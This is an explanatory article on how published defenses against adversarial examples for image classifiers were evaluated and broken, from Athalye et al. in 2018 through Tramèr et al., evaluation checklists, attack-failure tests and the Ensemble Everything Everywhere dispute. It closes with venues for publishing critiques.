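These studies covered one defense and one family of defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two defenses with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine papers relied on obfuscated gradients.

The table gives the original claims and the accuracy left after the new attacks. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the defenses cannot be ranked by these results.

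| Defense | Dataset | Original claim | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, including image quilting | ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | robust to a one-step attack | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | its designers' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
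| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | unlimited attack fooled the strongest model under 5% of the time | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | claim held | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted the first six as complete breaks and Defense-GAN as a partial one, for a total of seven of nine defenses circumvented. The first version of their paper counted differently, so figures quoted from it may not match.

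PixelDefend replaces each incoming image with a nearby one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because they expected the gradients to vanish and the attack to require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA, which replaces an unusable gradient with an approximation on the backward pass.

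Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input's internal features sit among those of its nearest neighbors. One detector used LID to identify adversarial examples, and its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that penalized suspicious LID scores. That attack failed because an image's nearest neighbors change as the image is modified, so the gradient computed for the current neighbors points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues instead ran an ordinary static attack, which ignored the detector and aimed only for high-confidence mistakes. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The static attack succeeded where the adaptive one had failed, because the adaptive one was badly built.

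The defense designers' replies are recorded mainly in two footnotes. LID's designers said they had intended it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The designers of the input transformations suggested that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who lacked full knowledge of the process. Neither group disputed the measured accuracy in its reply. Athalye and colleagues also thank designers of five of the seven defenses for discussion, though this doesn't show that the designers agreed with them.

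### What survived in 2018

Adversarial training was the main survivor. Its designers used PGD to search for the worst change δ to each image, and chose the network's weights θ to keep the loss on the changed images low:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network and N is the number of pixel values. Athalye and colleagues could fool such a model on some images, but not often enough to contradict its designers' claims. The designers had also run all the 2018 list's tests for gradient masking. At 47% accuracy, the model still misclassified more than half of the images under attack. Researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, and training against ℓ∞ changes gave limited protection against other kinds of changes.

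Athalye and colleagues could not much lower the accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training, because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack. They had reported 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget, compared with over 70% for plain adversarial training at the same budget.

Some designers had combined their defense with adversarial training, which made it hard to tell which part made the network robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained against their own weak attack, so the network had never learned to resist a strong one. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

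### Thirteen defenses from 2018 to 2020

Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether better testing habits had produced better defenses. They chose thirteen papers from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defense they selected, so they did not pick the sample by its results. They circumvented all thirteen. The designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

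Results for six of the defenses fit in one table. All six are on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8 brightness levels for five of them and about a third of that for ensemble diversity.

| Defense | Accuracy in the earlier evaluation | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
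| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

"Circumvented" covers a wide range of outcomes here. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, so they only needed to bring accuracy well below the claimed figure. In the last three rows, little of the remaining robustness comes from the new idea. Mixup inference averages the network's answers over mixtures of the input with other images, but the underlying model scored 42.5% without any mixing. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, ended up below the 40% or more that adversarial training gives by itself. The asymmetrical defense also fell below ordinary adversarial training.

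*The Odds are Odd*, a detector from ICML 2019, shows how a designer's own adaptive test can go wrong. It rests on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile, so that a little random noise changes the network's answer more than it would for an ordinary image. For an input x with predicted class y, the detector computes how far the logit of each other class i trails behind, then measures how much noise δ changes that gap on average:

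$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{\big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big)}_{s_2}$$

The detector rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold for any class i. The term s₂ is class y's lead over class i without noise, and s₁ is class i's lead over class y with noise, which is negative when i is behind. For an ordinary image, the two nearly cancel. For example, if y leads by 6 without noise and by 5.5 with it, then s₂ = 6, s₁ = −5.5 and the score is 0.5.

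PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class. That class's lead might be 25 without noise and 10 with it, for a score of 15, which the detector would flag. The C&W attack instead stops at the smallest change that works, which leaves the image just across the boundary with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise then tips the image back, and if class i is ahead by 4 on average, the score is 4.1, which the detector can also pick up.

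Because the detector used random noise, the paper also tested it against PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. This made the adversarial examples less sensitive to noise and lowered s₁. But PGD was still maximizing confidence, so s₂ stayed abnormally large. The paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues instead used their matching attack, here minimizing the distance between the logits of the adversarial image x′ and those of an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class:

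$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The classifier gives an image that matches an ordinary one in this way a normal level of confidence, and the image is usually no more sensitive to noise. The classifier got every such image wrong. The detector caught 17% of them when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. With EOT added to the new objective, it caught none, a lower rate than the one at which it wrongly flagged ordinary images. Another group independently published a very similar attack.

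The designers had thus applied a suitable technique to the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the detector would do better on an adversarially trained classifier, where it is harder to make an input's logits match those of another class.

### How common adaptive testing became

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They cited the study of ten detectors for the 2017 figure and the ICLR case study for the 2018 figure. They did not explain how they counted, or what a test had to include to qualify as adaptive.

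The count depends heavily on the definition. One third of the nine ICLR papers would be three, but Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all nine argued for high robustness to adaptive white-box attacks. Thermometer encoding would count as an attempt, but might not count as a serious one. For 2020, Tramèr and colleagues noted that three of the thirteen papers they examined contained no explicit adaptive analysis. The other ten make up 77%, so "nearly all" is generous if the estimate rests on this sample.

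The three samples were also selected differently. The first consists of early papers on detection, the second of papers that one conference accepted, and the third of a deliberately varied selection from three conferences. None is a random sample of the defenses published in its year, so the figures cannot give the rate for the whole field, and they are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. They also cannot show why practice changed. Tramèr and colleagues plausibly credited community efforts and guidelines, but attacks had also become easier to run and designers had seen earlier defenses fail.

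### From missing attacks to weak ones

The figures also don't measure the quality of the testing, which had become the main problem by 2020. Much of the trouble with the tests of ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, was that the testers stopped too early. They used several attacks, but three were closely related, and each ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and to 7% with three attempts per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back toward the original, and after some repetitions they had fooled the model on every image.

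The asymmetrical defense was a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to hold. It trains one detector for each class. In one version, a separate classifier predicts a class, and the detector for that class must accept the image. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. This could mean raising the "truck" detector's score when the classifier predicted "cat", even though only the "cat" detector's score mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into predicting it and raised only the matching detector's score. They tried every wrong class this way and kept the best result, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

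Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break any of the thirteen defenses. The 2018 breaks had required new tools such as BPDA, but by 2020 designers had the same tools as their critics and often misapplied them. Papers commonly reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Reviewers in 2017 could object that a paper had no adaptive attack, but by 2020 most papers had one, and reviewers had to judge whether it was strong enough to reveal a weakness.

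## What does the guidance ask authors and reviewers to check?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, contains a checklist for people who build defenses and for readers and reviewers. Tramèr and colleagues added advice on how to design the attack. Later researchers wrote tests for whether an attack works at all. A reviewer can request these tests without first breaking the defense.

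### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included each item on the list because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws it would have revealed. They sorted the items roughly into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases.

To avoid a severe flaw that could invalidate their whole claim, designers should state a precise threat model, attack the complete defense adaptively, run basic sanity tests, and describe every attack and its settings. They should also report accuracy on clean images, because a defense that misclassifies many of them may be useless where attacks are rare. A detector could catch every attack by rejecting everything, so its designers should show how many clean inputs it rejects at each threshold.

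Releasing the code and the trained model also belongs in this tier. An eight-page conference paper often can't describe a defense completely, and small details determine whether an attack works. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as they spent attacking them.

The common pitfalls apply to many defenses, but not all:

- **Similar attacks.** The basic iterative method differs from PGD only in its starting point, so running both adds little. Designers should include an attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the top label. The second kind is slow, and such attacks may need over 100,000 queries, but a defense has fewer ways to stop it by accident.
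- **Randomness.** A tester should first fix the random numbers. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack probably has a fault.
- **Too few steps.** Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defense took a million. Few realistic attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
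- **Outdated comparisons.** If a rival defense claimed 99% and a later attack cut that to 80%, designers should compare their result with 80%.

The special cases matter for fewer papers. One is to try both targeted and untargeted attacks, because one can work where the other fails. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the right class, while targeted attacks raise the score of a wrong one. Another is to remove the parts of the defense meant to provide security and attack what remains. If that attack also fails, some supporting part is probably interfering with it. Designers who invent an attack should also test it on a model they know to be weak, because it is easy to write an attack that never works.

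Carlini and colleagues preferred a short results table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defense, to a very long one of similar, unadapted attacks.

### Designing the attack

Tramèr and colleagues based their advice on the thirteen defenses they broke. They mainly recommended keeping attacks simple, starting with gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding a component only when the simpler attack fails. A simple attack leaves less room for error, and when it fails the tester can find out why.

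One of the thirteen, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change its label. Its designers attacked it with a loss that combined four terms, which are hard to optimize together. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the network misclassified with high confidence. They then searched the straight line between that example and the original image for a point that withstood noise but was close enough to the decision boundary to pass the second test. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

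They also advise attacking the whole defense, including any step that processes the image before classification. The designers of a defense based on the Fourier transform computed adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then showed that these examples became harmless when compressed. The compression was differentiable, so an attacker could include it in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues did this and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, about the same as for an undefended network.

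For a complicated defense, it often helps to find the part that decides the outcome and base the attack's loss on that part. A generative classifier in the sample used three networks, four scoring terms and a detector, but only one of the terms differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker may leave parts of a defense out of the loss, but must still check the results against the complete system. In this case, evading the detector took some further work.

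If a good loss function is hard to optimize, the tester should change the optimizer. The k-Winners-Take-All network has such a jagged loss surface that the gradient at one point is a poor indicator of how the loss changes nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which gave a usable direction.

### A loss that even a perfect optimizer cannot rescue

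A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The designers' attack on asymmetrical adversarial training shows what happens without that property. The generative version of this defense has no separate classifier. The detector for class i gives the image a score $h_i$, and the defense answers with the class that has the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. For an image x with correct class y, the designers searched for a changed image x′ that maximized

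$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the correct class is "cat", the threshold is 2, and the budget allows two changed images with these invented scores:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Designers' loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 8 | Cat |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Dog |

If image B fools the defense and image A does not, but A has the higher loss, a perfect optimizer would return A and the tester would record a failed attack. More steps, more restarts or better gradients would not help, because the optimizer has already found the maximum loss.

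Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class t at a time here too, and maximized its lead over every other class:

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

With "dog" as the target, A scores −1 and B scores 1, so the attack now ranks B above A. Once the target's lead passes a small constant, the attack raises $h_t$ to get over the rejection threshold. With 100 PGD steps for each wrong class, this attack lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. A reviewer can find this kind of fault without running experiments by asking whether an image could have a high loss and still be classified correctly.

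An inconsistent loss can still produce a successful attack. EMPIR, another of the thirteen, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew it did not match the vote, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. They concluded that their themes were not hard rules. The adversarial examples prove that this attack worked, whatever its loss, so consistency matters most when an attack fails and its designers present the failure as evidence of robustness.

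### Six signs that an attack has failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, argued that researchers had mostly neglected the 2019 advice because it is hard to apply. As evidence they cited the thirteen defenses, which they said were published after the checklist, although at least one, the Fourier defense, had appeared in 2018. They proposed automating part of the work with six indicators that a program computes while an attack runs.

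| Failure | What the indicator detects | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Approximate the faulty layer (BPDA) |
| Noisy loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Discarded success | The attack passes an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless image | Return the best image found |
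| Early stop | The best loss is still improving noticeably over the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defense | Include the missing parts in the attack |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The tester checks the first two indicators on a few images and fixes any problem before running the full attack. After the run, the tester checks the next three and repeats the attack on any images they flag. If the attack fails and no indicator flags a problem, the tester tries it with an unlimited budget. Pintor and colleagues could not automate the last two fixes in the table, which require someone to understand the defense.

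The projected gradient descent (PGD) code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This discarded successful attacks, so a designer who used a standard library carefully could still overestimate a defense's robustness without knowing it.

Pintor and colleagues applied the method to seven defenses, using 100 test images for each. They chose most of these defenses because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were wrong. The method raised at least one flag for every original evaluation. Fixing the evaluations lowered the defenses' accuracies from between 32% and 95% to at most 9%. The method raised no flags for evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, which the researchers considered sound.

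Pintor and colleagues then ran two automated attacks on six other models from recent papers, and the unlimited attack failed on some images for every model. These failures cast doubt on the attacks but don't show that the models are weak. They acknowledge that a run without flags doesn't show that a model is robust either.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that, to reject a robustness claim, critics should only have to show that the designers' attack was too weak to find an adversarial example. Critics had usually been expected to produce one themselves. They compared this to mathematics, where mathematicians can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without proving that the theorem is false.

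The binarization test by Zimmermann and colleagues checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. For each test image, the tester draws random points well inside the perturbation budget and one or more points exactly at its limit. The tester then replaces the defended network's last layer with one trained to separate the inner points from those at the limit, and keeps the other layers unchanged. The new network puts the original image in the same class as the inner points, so each point at the limit is an adversarial example within the budget. The tester runs the defense designers' attack on this network and scores it by the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

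Random search serves as a control, with about as many guesses as the attack had queries. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse.

For a defense with a detector, the planted example must also get past the detector. An attack could pass this version of the test while ignoring the detector, so a sound attack must also pass a second version, which requires it to find an input that the detector rejects.

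The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen published defenses failed the test. Two of those eleven defenses had not been broken before. On one of these, by Sarkar and others, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The code let some of the network's internal statistics, and therefore the model, change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted example for 100% of images, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

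The other defense was a detector by Yang and others, who had tested it with an attack that targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the reversed one. A new attack that also matched the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. EMPIR's designers used a working attack but had it move images away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label. When the network was already wrong, the attack could make its prediction correct. The test didn't reveal this bug because the planted network classifies every original image correctly, so the two labels are the same. For the other defense, random search found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

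Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test. A break still counts when the attack scores low, because the adversarial examples prove it. All thirteen original evaluations had overestimated robustness, so the figure of eleven out of thirteen measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how often it would reject a good one.

### Comparing the attack programs

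*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack programs themselves. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same models with the same query limit. Different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results, and the code for some attacks contained a total of five errors.

To score an attack, they first pool all the attacks by taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. They then compare the attack's curve of accuracy against budget with the pooled curve:

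$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the pooled attacks fool the model on every image. A is the area under the attack's curve up to that budget, and A* is the same area under the pooled curve. Suppose ρ is 0.8, $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 brightness levels, A is 4 and A* is 3. Then $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 8, and the attack scores (8 − 4)/(8 − 3), or 0.8. It would score 1 if it matched the pooled result on every image. The final ranking averages the scores over several models.

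*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench as a way to choose a reliable attack for later evaluations. AttackBench can help testers avoid faulty code, but even its highest-ranked attack is static until someone adapts it to the defense.

These tools have not settled how to evaluate robustness reliably. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness results as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with an automated testing tool, rates the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". One reason is a finding that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

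### Reviewing a results table

Suppose a paper claims 62% robust accuracy for a new CIFAR-10 defense, and supports the claim with these invented results:

| Attack | Budget ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 8/255 | 45% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 62% |
| Transfer from another model | 8/255 | 40% |
| PGD | 64/255 | 60% |

**PGD does 17 points worse than a single step.** This is a warning sign of gradient masking. The reviewer should ask for plots of the loss at each step for a few images and of accuracy against the number of steps. If the loss jumps around, the designers should try a smaller step size. If the loss stays flat, they should look for a layer that blocks the gradient and approximate it.

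The transfer attack does better than both white-box attacks, which also points to gradient masking. The reviewer should ask on which images only the transfer attack succeeded, and request a gradient-free attack and a label-only attack on the defense itself. The designers should also report accuracy under the most effective attack for each image. This can't exceed 40%, and will be lower if the one-step attack succeeded on any image where the transfer attack failed.

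**A budget eight times larger hardly helps the attack.** Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, so at a budget of 64/255 (about 0.25), accuracy should be near 10%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes. The reviewer should request a curve of accuracy against budget that continues until accuracy reaches zero. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so accuracy above 10% at that point would prove that the attack is faulty.

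The 60% accuracy at the 64/255 budget is too high. The transferred images reduce accuracy to 40% with changes that fit within 8/255, and any such change also fits within 64/255, so accuracy at the larger budget can be at most 40%. The designers should rescore the larger budget with those images included.

The table also lacks clean accuracy, the number of steps and any attack designed for this defense. Repairing PGD would give the paper a working static attack, but the reviewer should still ask for an adaptive one, ideally with its score on the binarization test. Until then, the results support only an upper bound of 40% on robust accuracy.

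### Does a checklist invite box-ticking?

The invented results satisfy one item on the 2019 list because PGD's success rate rose with the budget, from 38% to 40%. A reviewer who applied the list mechanically would pass them on that item.

Something similar happened with the defense based on error-correcting codes, whose designers ran the right check but misread the result. They plotted accuracy against the budget, saw accuracy fall, and presented the curve as "crucial evidence" that they were not relying on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5.

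In the first item of their checklist, Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow it mindlessly, and they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A worthless defense could satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses known in 2019, did not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues wanted reviewers to use the list to find possible flaws and then judge whether each one mattered for the defense under review. Tramèr and colleagues likewise asked designers not to copy their attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

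This answer is correct, but it gives little help to a reviewer who has little time and no experience of breaking defenses. The later tests help by giving such a reviewer a specific result to request. They can also become a formality, since almost any attack would pass an easy enough version of the binarization test. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and ask designers of unusual defenses to write their own tests.

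Carlini and colleagues thought that outside researchers should keep re-evaluating defenses even if every designer followed all the advice. In 2019 they counted only one paper that set out to re-evaluate defenses for every ten that proposed them.

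## How did breaking published defenses become publishable work?

Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for their 2018 study of nine ICLR defenses. The award showed that a leading venue would publish work on breaking other people's defenses. Their paper also uses most of the conventions that critics of defenses now try to follow.

### The conventions

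Critics usually pick defenses that a good conference has accepted, because they would learn little about the field from breaking a weak unpublished manuscript. They then need a working copy of the defense. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete source code available, and they implemented the defenses themselves. A rebuilt defense can differ from the original. For PixelDefend, they used a later version of the designers' generative model because somebody had already trained one.

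When critics reimplement a defense and break it, its designers can object that the copy was faulty. The best answer is to reproduce the original result first. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues used the designers' attack to reproduce the claimed 80% accuracy before reporting the result of their own attack.

Critics also keep to the threat model the designers chose. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues made their task harder by aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. Many ImageNet classes are similar, so making a classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman doesn't prove much.

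Before publishing, critics write to the defense's designers, who know it best and may spot a mistake in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen defenses in 2020, and the designers of twelve confirmed the breaks. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a case that went badly. Carlini emailed one team six times in six weeks about a fix that the team said would stop his attack. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, without success, and published his account on his website. The designers sent new code three weeks later.

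The last convention is to release the attack. Athalye and colleagues also released their copies of the defenses so that anyone could check the results.

### What reviewers were accepting

Besides reporting which defenses failed, the 2018 paper explained why they had seemed to work and introduced a technique, BPDA, that other researchers could use. NeurIPS published the 2020 paper although it offered no new technique. Tramèr and colleagues observed that earlier papers of this kind had concentrated on showing that a defense was ineffective, and they instead explained how to arrive at a working attack.

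Both papers also covered many defenses at once. Breaking one defense with a known tool produces neither a new method nor a survey, so the result tends to appear as a short note online. Carlini and Wagner's first paper on defensive distillation was such a note, and in 2017 they wrote another on MagNet, a defense that cleans up images before classifying them. In a more recent note, the critics made a serious mistake of their own.

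### The break of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense with two main parts in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024). The first turns each image into a stack of four versions, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, and adds noise, small shifts and slight changes of color and contrast. The network classifies the whole stack at once. They took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye.

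The second part relies on their observation that an attack which makes a network see a dog as a car often leaves its inner layers still seeing a dog. They attached a classifier to each of many layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose three such classifiers give these invented scores, and an attacker has fooled only the third:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 2 | 0 |
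| Classifier 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Classifier 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

Averaging gives "dog", because one classifier's extreme score outweighs the scores of the other two. CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally, it takes a middle value for each class, here the median, and "cat" wins by 0 to −2. The attacker has to fool a second classifier to change the answer.

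Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes. They used the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 points above the best existing method. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. They measured all four with AutoAttack, a ready-made set of attacks that testers run the same way on every defense.

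Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a second kind of evidence. Attacks on an ordinary network produce changes that look like noise to a person, but attacks on their network produced changes that looked like the target class. They proposed that if people can make sense of the attacks on a model, the model will also be robust. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, so it had not been through review for the main conference.

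On 22 November 2024, before that conference began, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) wrote in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defense was not robust. They granted that the human-looking gradients were perhaps more convincing than the accuracy figures, but reported that a tailored attack reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

That figure was wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he got different results when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, and then read the critics' code. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel that starts at 100 should end between 92 and 108, but with this bug it could reach 116 after two rounds and 140 after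 five. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8 levels after the second round and 23.6 after the third. One finished image had changed by 83 levels, which a person could easily see.

So the critics had broken their own convention about the threat model without noticing. They would have caught the bug immediately if they had measured the distance between each finished image and its original. The first author agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on 10 December, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later.

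Zhang and colleagues then repaired the attack and, in February 2025, issued a corrected paper with a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Robust accuracy now fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The paper also includes the evidence of gradient masking, which is that the loss surface was full of spikes and the pass rate on a unit test for attacks was only 60%, when a sound attack should pass nearly every time.

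Fort still thought the critics had underestimated the defense. They had attacked a version from a quick public demonstration, which probably explains why their CIFAR-10 figure starts at 62% rather than 72%. He ran attacks within the proper budget on a stronger version that combines 54 layers, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than 14%, but it comes from a designer attacking his own defense. If the true figure is near 20%, the stronger version's accuracy is less than half the 48% first claimed and far below that of the earlier method it was supposed to beat.

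Fort's other, more interesting argument is that some successful attacks also change what people see. He showed two successfully attacked images to a lecture audience in Lausanne, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the altered house a road, as the model did, and the altered sea a mountain. If a change within the budget alters what people see, it seems odd to count the model's answer as a failure. But two images and a short list of options can't show how often this happens, and Fort says only that it was "not infrequently". For this argument to save the original claim, such changes would have to account for most of the successful attacks.

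So the defense was broken, though less completely than the first version of the note reported.

### Breaks in privacy research

Critics have challenged privacy methods in much the same way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, collect examples from across machine learning, including a paper that ICML named an outstanding paper in 2022. That paper proposed protecting people's data with dataset condensation, which replaces a training set with a much smaller synthetic one. Carlini and two co-authors replied that statistical tests showed no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that an established method of private training did better. They also objected to the proof because one of its assumptions was stronger than its conclusion.

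This reply required more than a successful attack. Critics can challenge a defense against adversarial examples by lowering its reported robust accuracy, but here they had to show that the method was worse than a simpler alternative.

InstaHide, a scheme for disguising private training images, was an even more awkward case. Carlini complained in 2020 that its designers called it private "without ever saying what that means". Critics who promise to stay within a scheme's stated threat model can't do so if its designers never stated one. Carlini and others published an attack on this kind of scheme anyway, but designers who haven't defined privacy can always answer that the attack broke some property other than the one they meant.

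### Where such papers can appear

Some security conferences invite this work. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for its August 2026 security symposium asked for replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results". It also required authors to supply their code and data at submission or explain why they could not, and it accepted papers only on the condition that the supplied material stay public. If other venues did the same, critics would rarely have to rebuild a defense from its description.

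The same call warned that USENIX Security is a systems conference and that machine-learning papers must matter to the wider systems security community. A paper that broke a classifier of tiny images might not meet that condition.

Machine-learning researchers have had several smaller outlets for critiques of other papers. ICLR ran a reproducibility challenge in 2018 that grew into a conference, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies. Anyone can also post a public comment on an ICLR submission. Schaeffer and colleagues say these outlets get little attention, and give the example of a critique that has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it criticizes. That comparison is a bit unfair, since most papers get far fewer citations than a famous one, whether they criticize it or not.

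They propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same standing as the main one. As of 2025, they wrote, the largest machine-learning conferences could neither force authors to withdraw a flawed paper nor attach a correction to it. Reviewers get a few weeks per paper, often too little time to find a deep flaw, and NeurIPS had just received over 27,000 submissions. In the proposed track, critics could take as long as they needed, reviewers would judge their work by criteria written for critiques, and the conference would link each critique to the original paper. They suggest starting with a pilot.

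NeurIPS did something similar in 2021, when it created a track for datasets and benchmarks after deciding that the main track gave people too little reason to work on them.

### Is it worth anyone's while?

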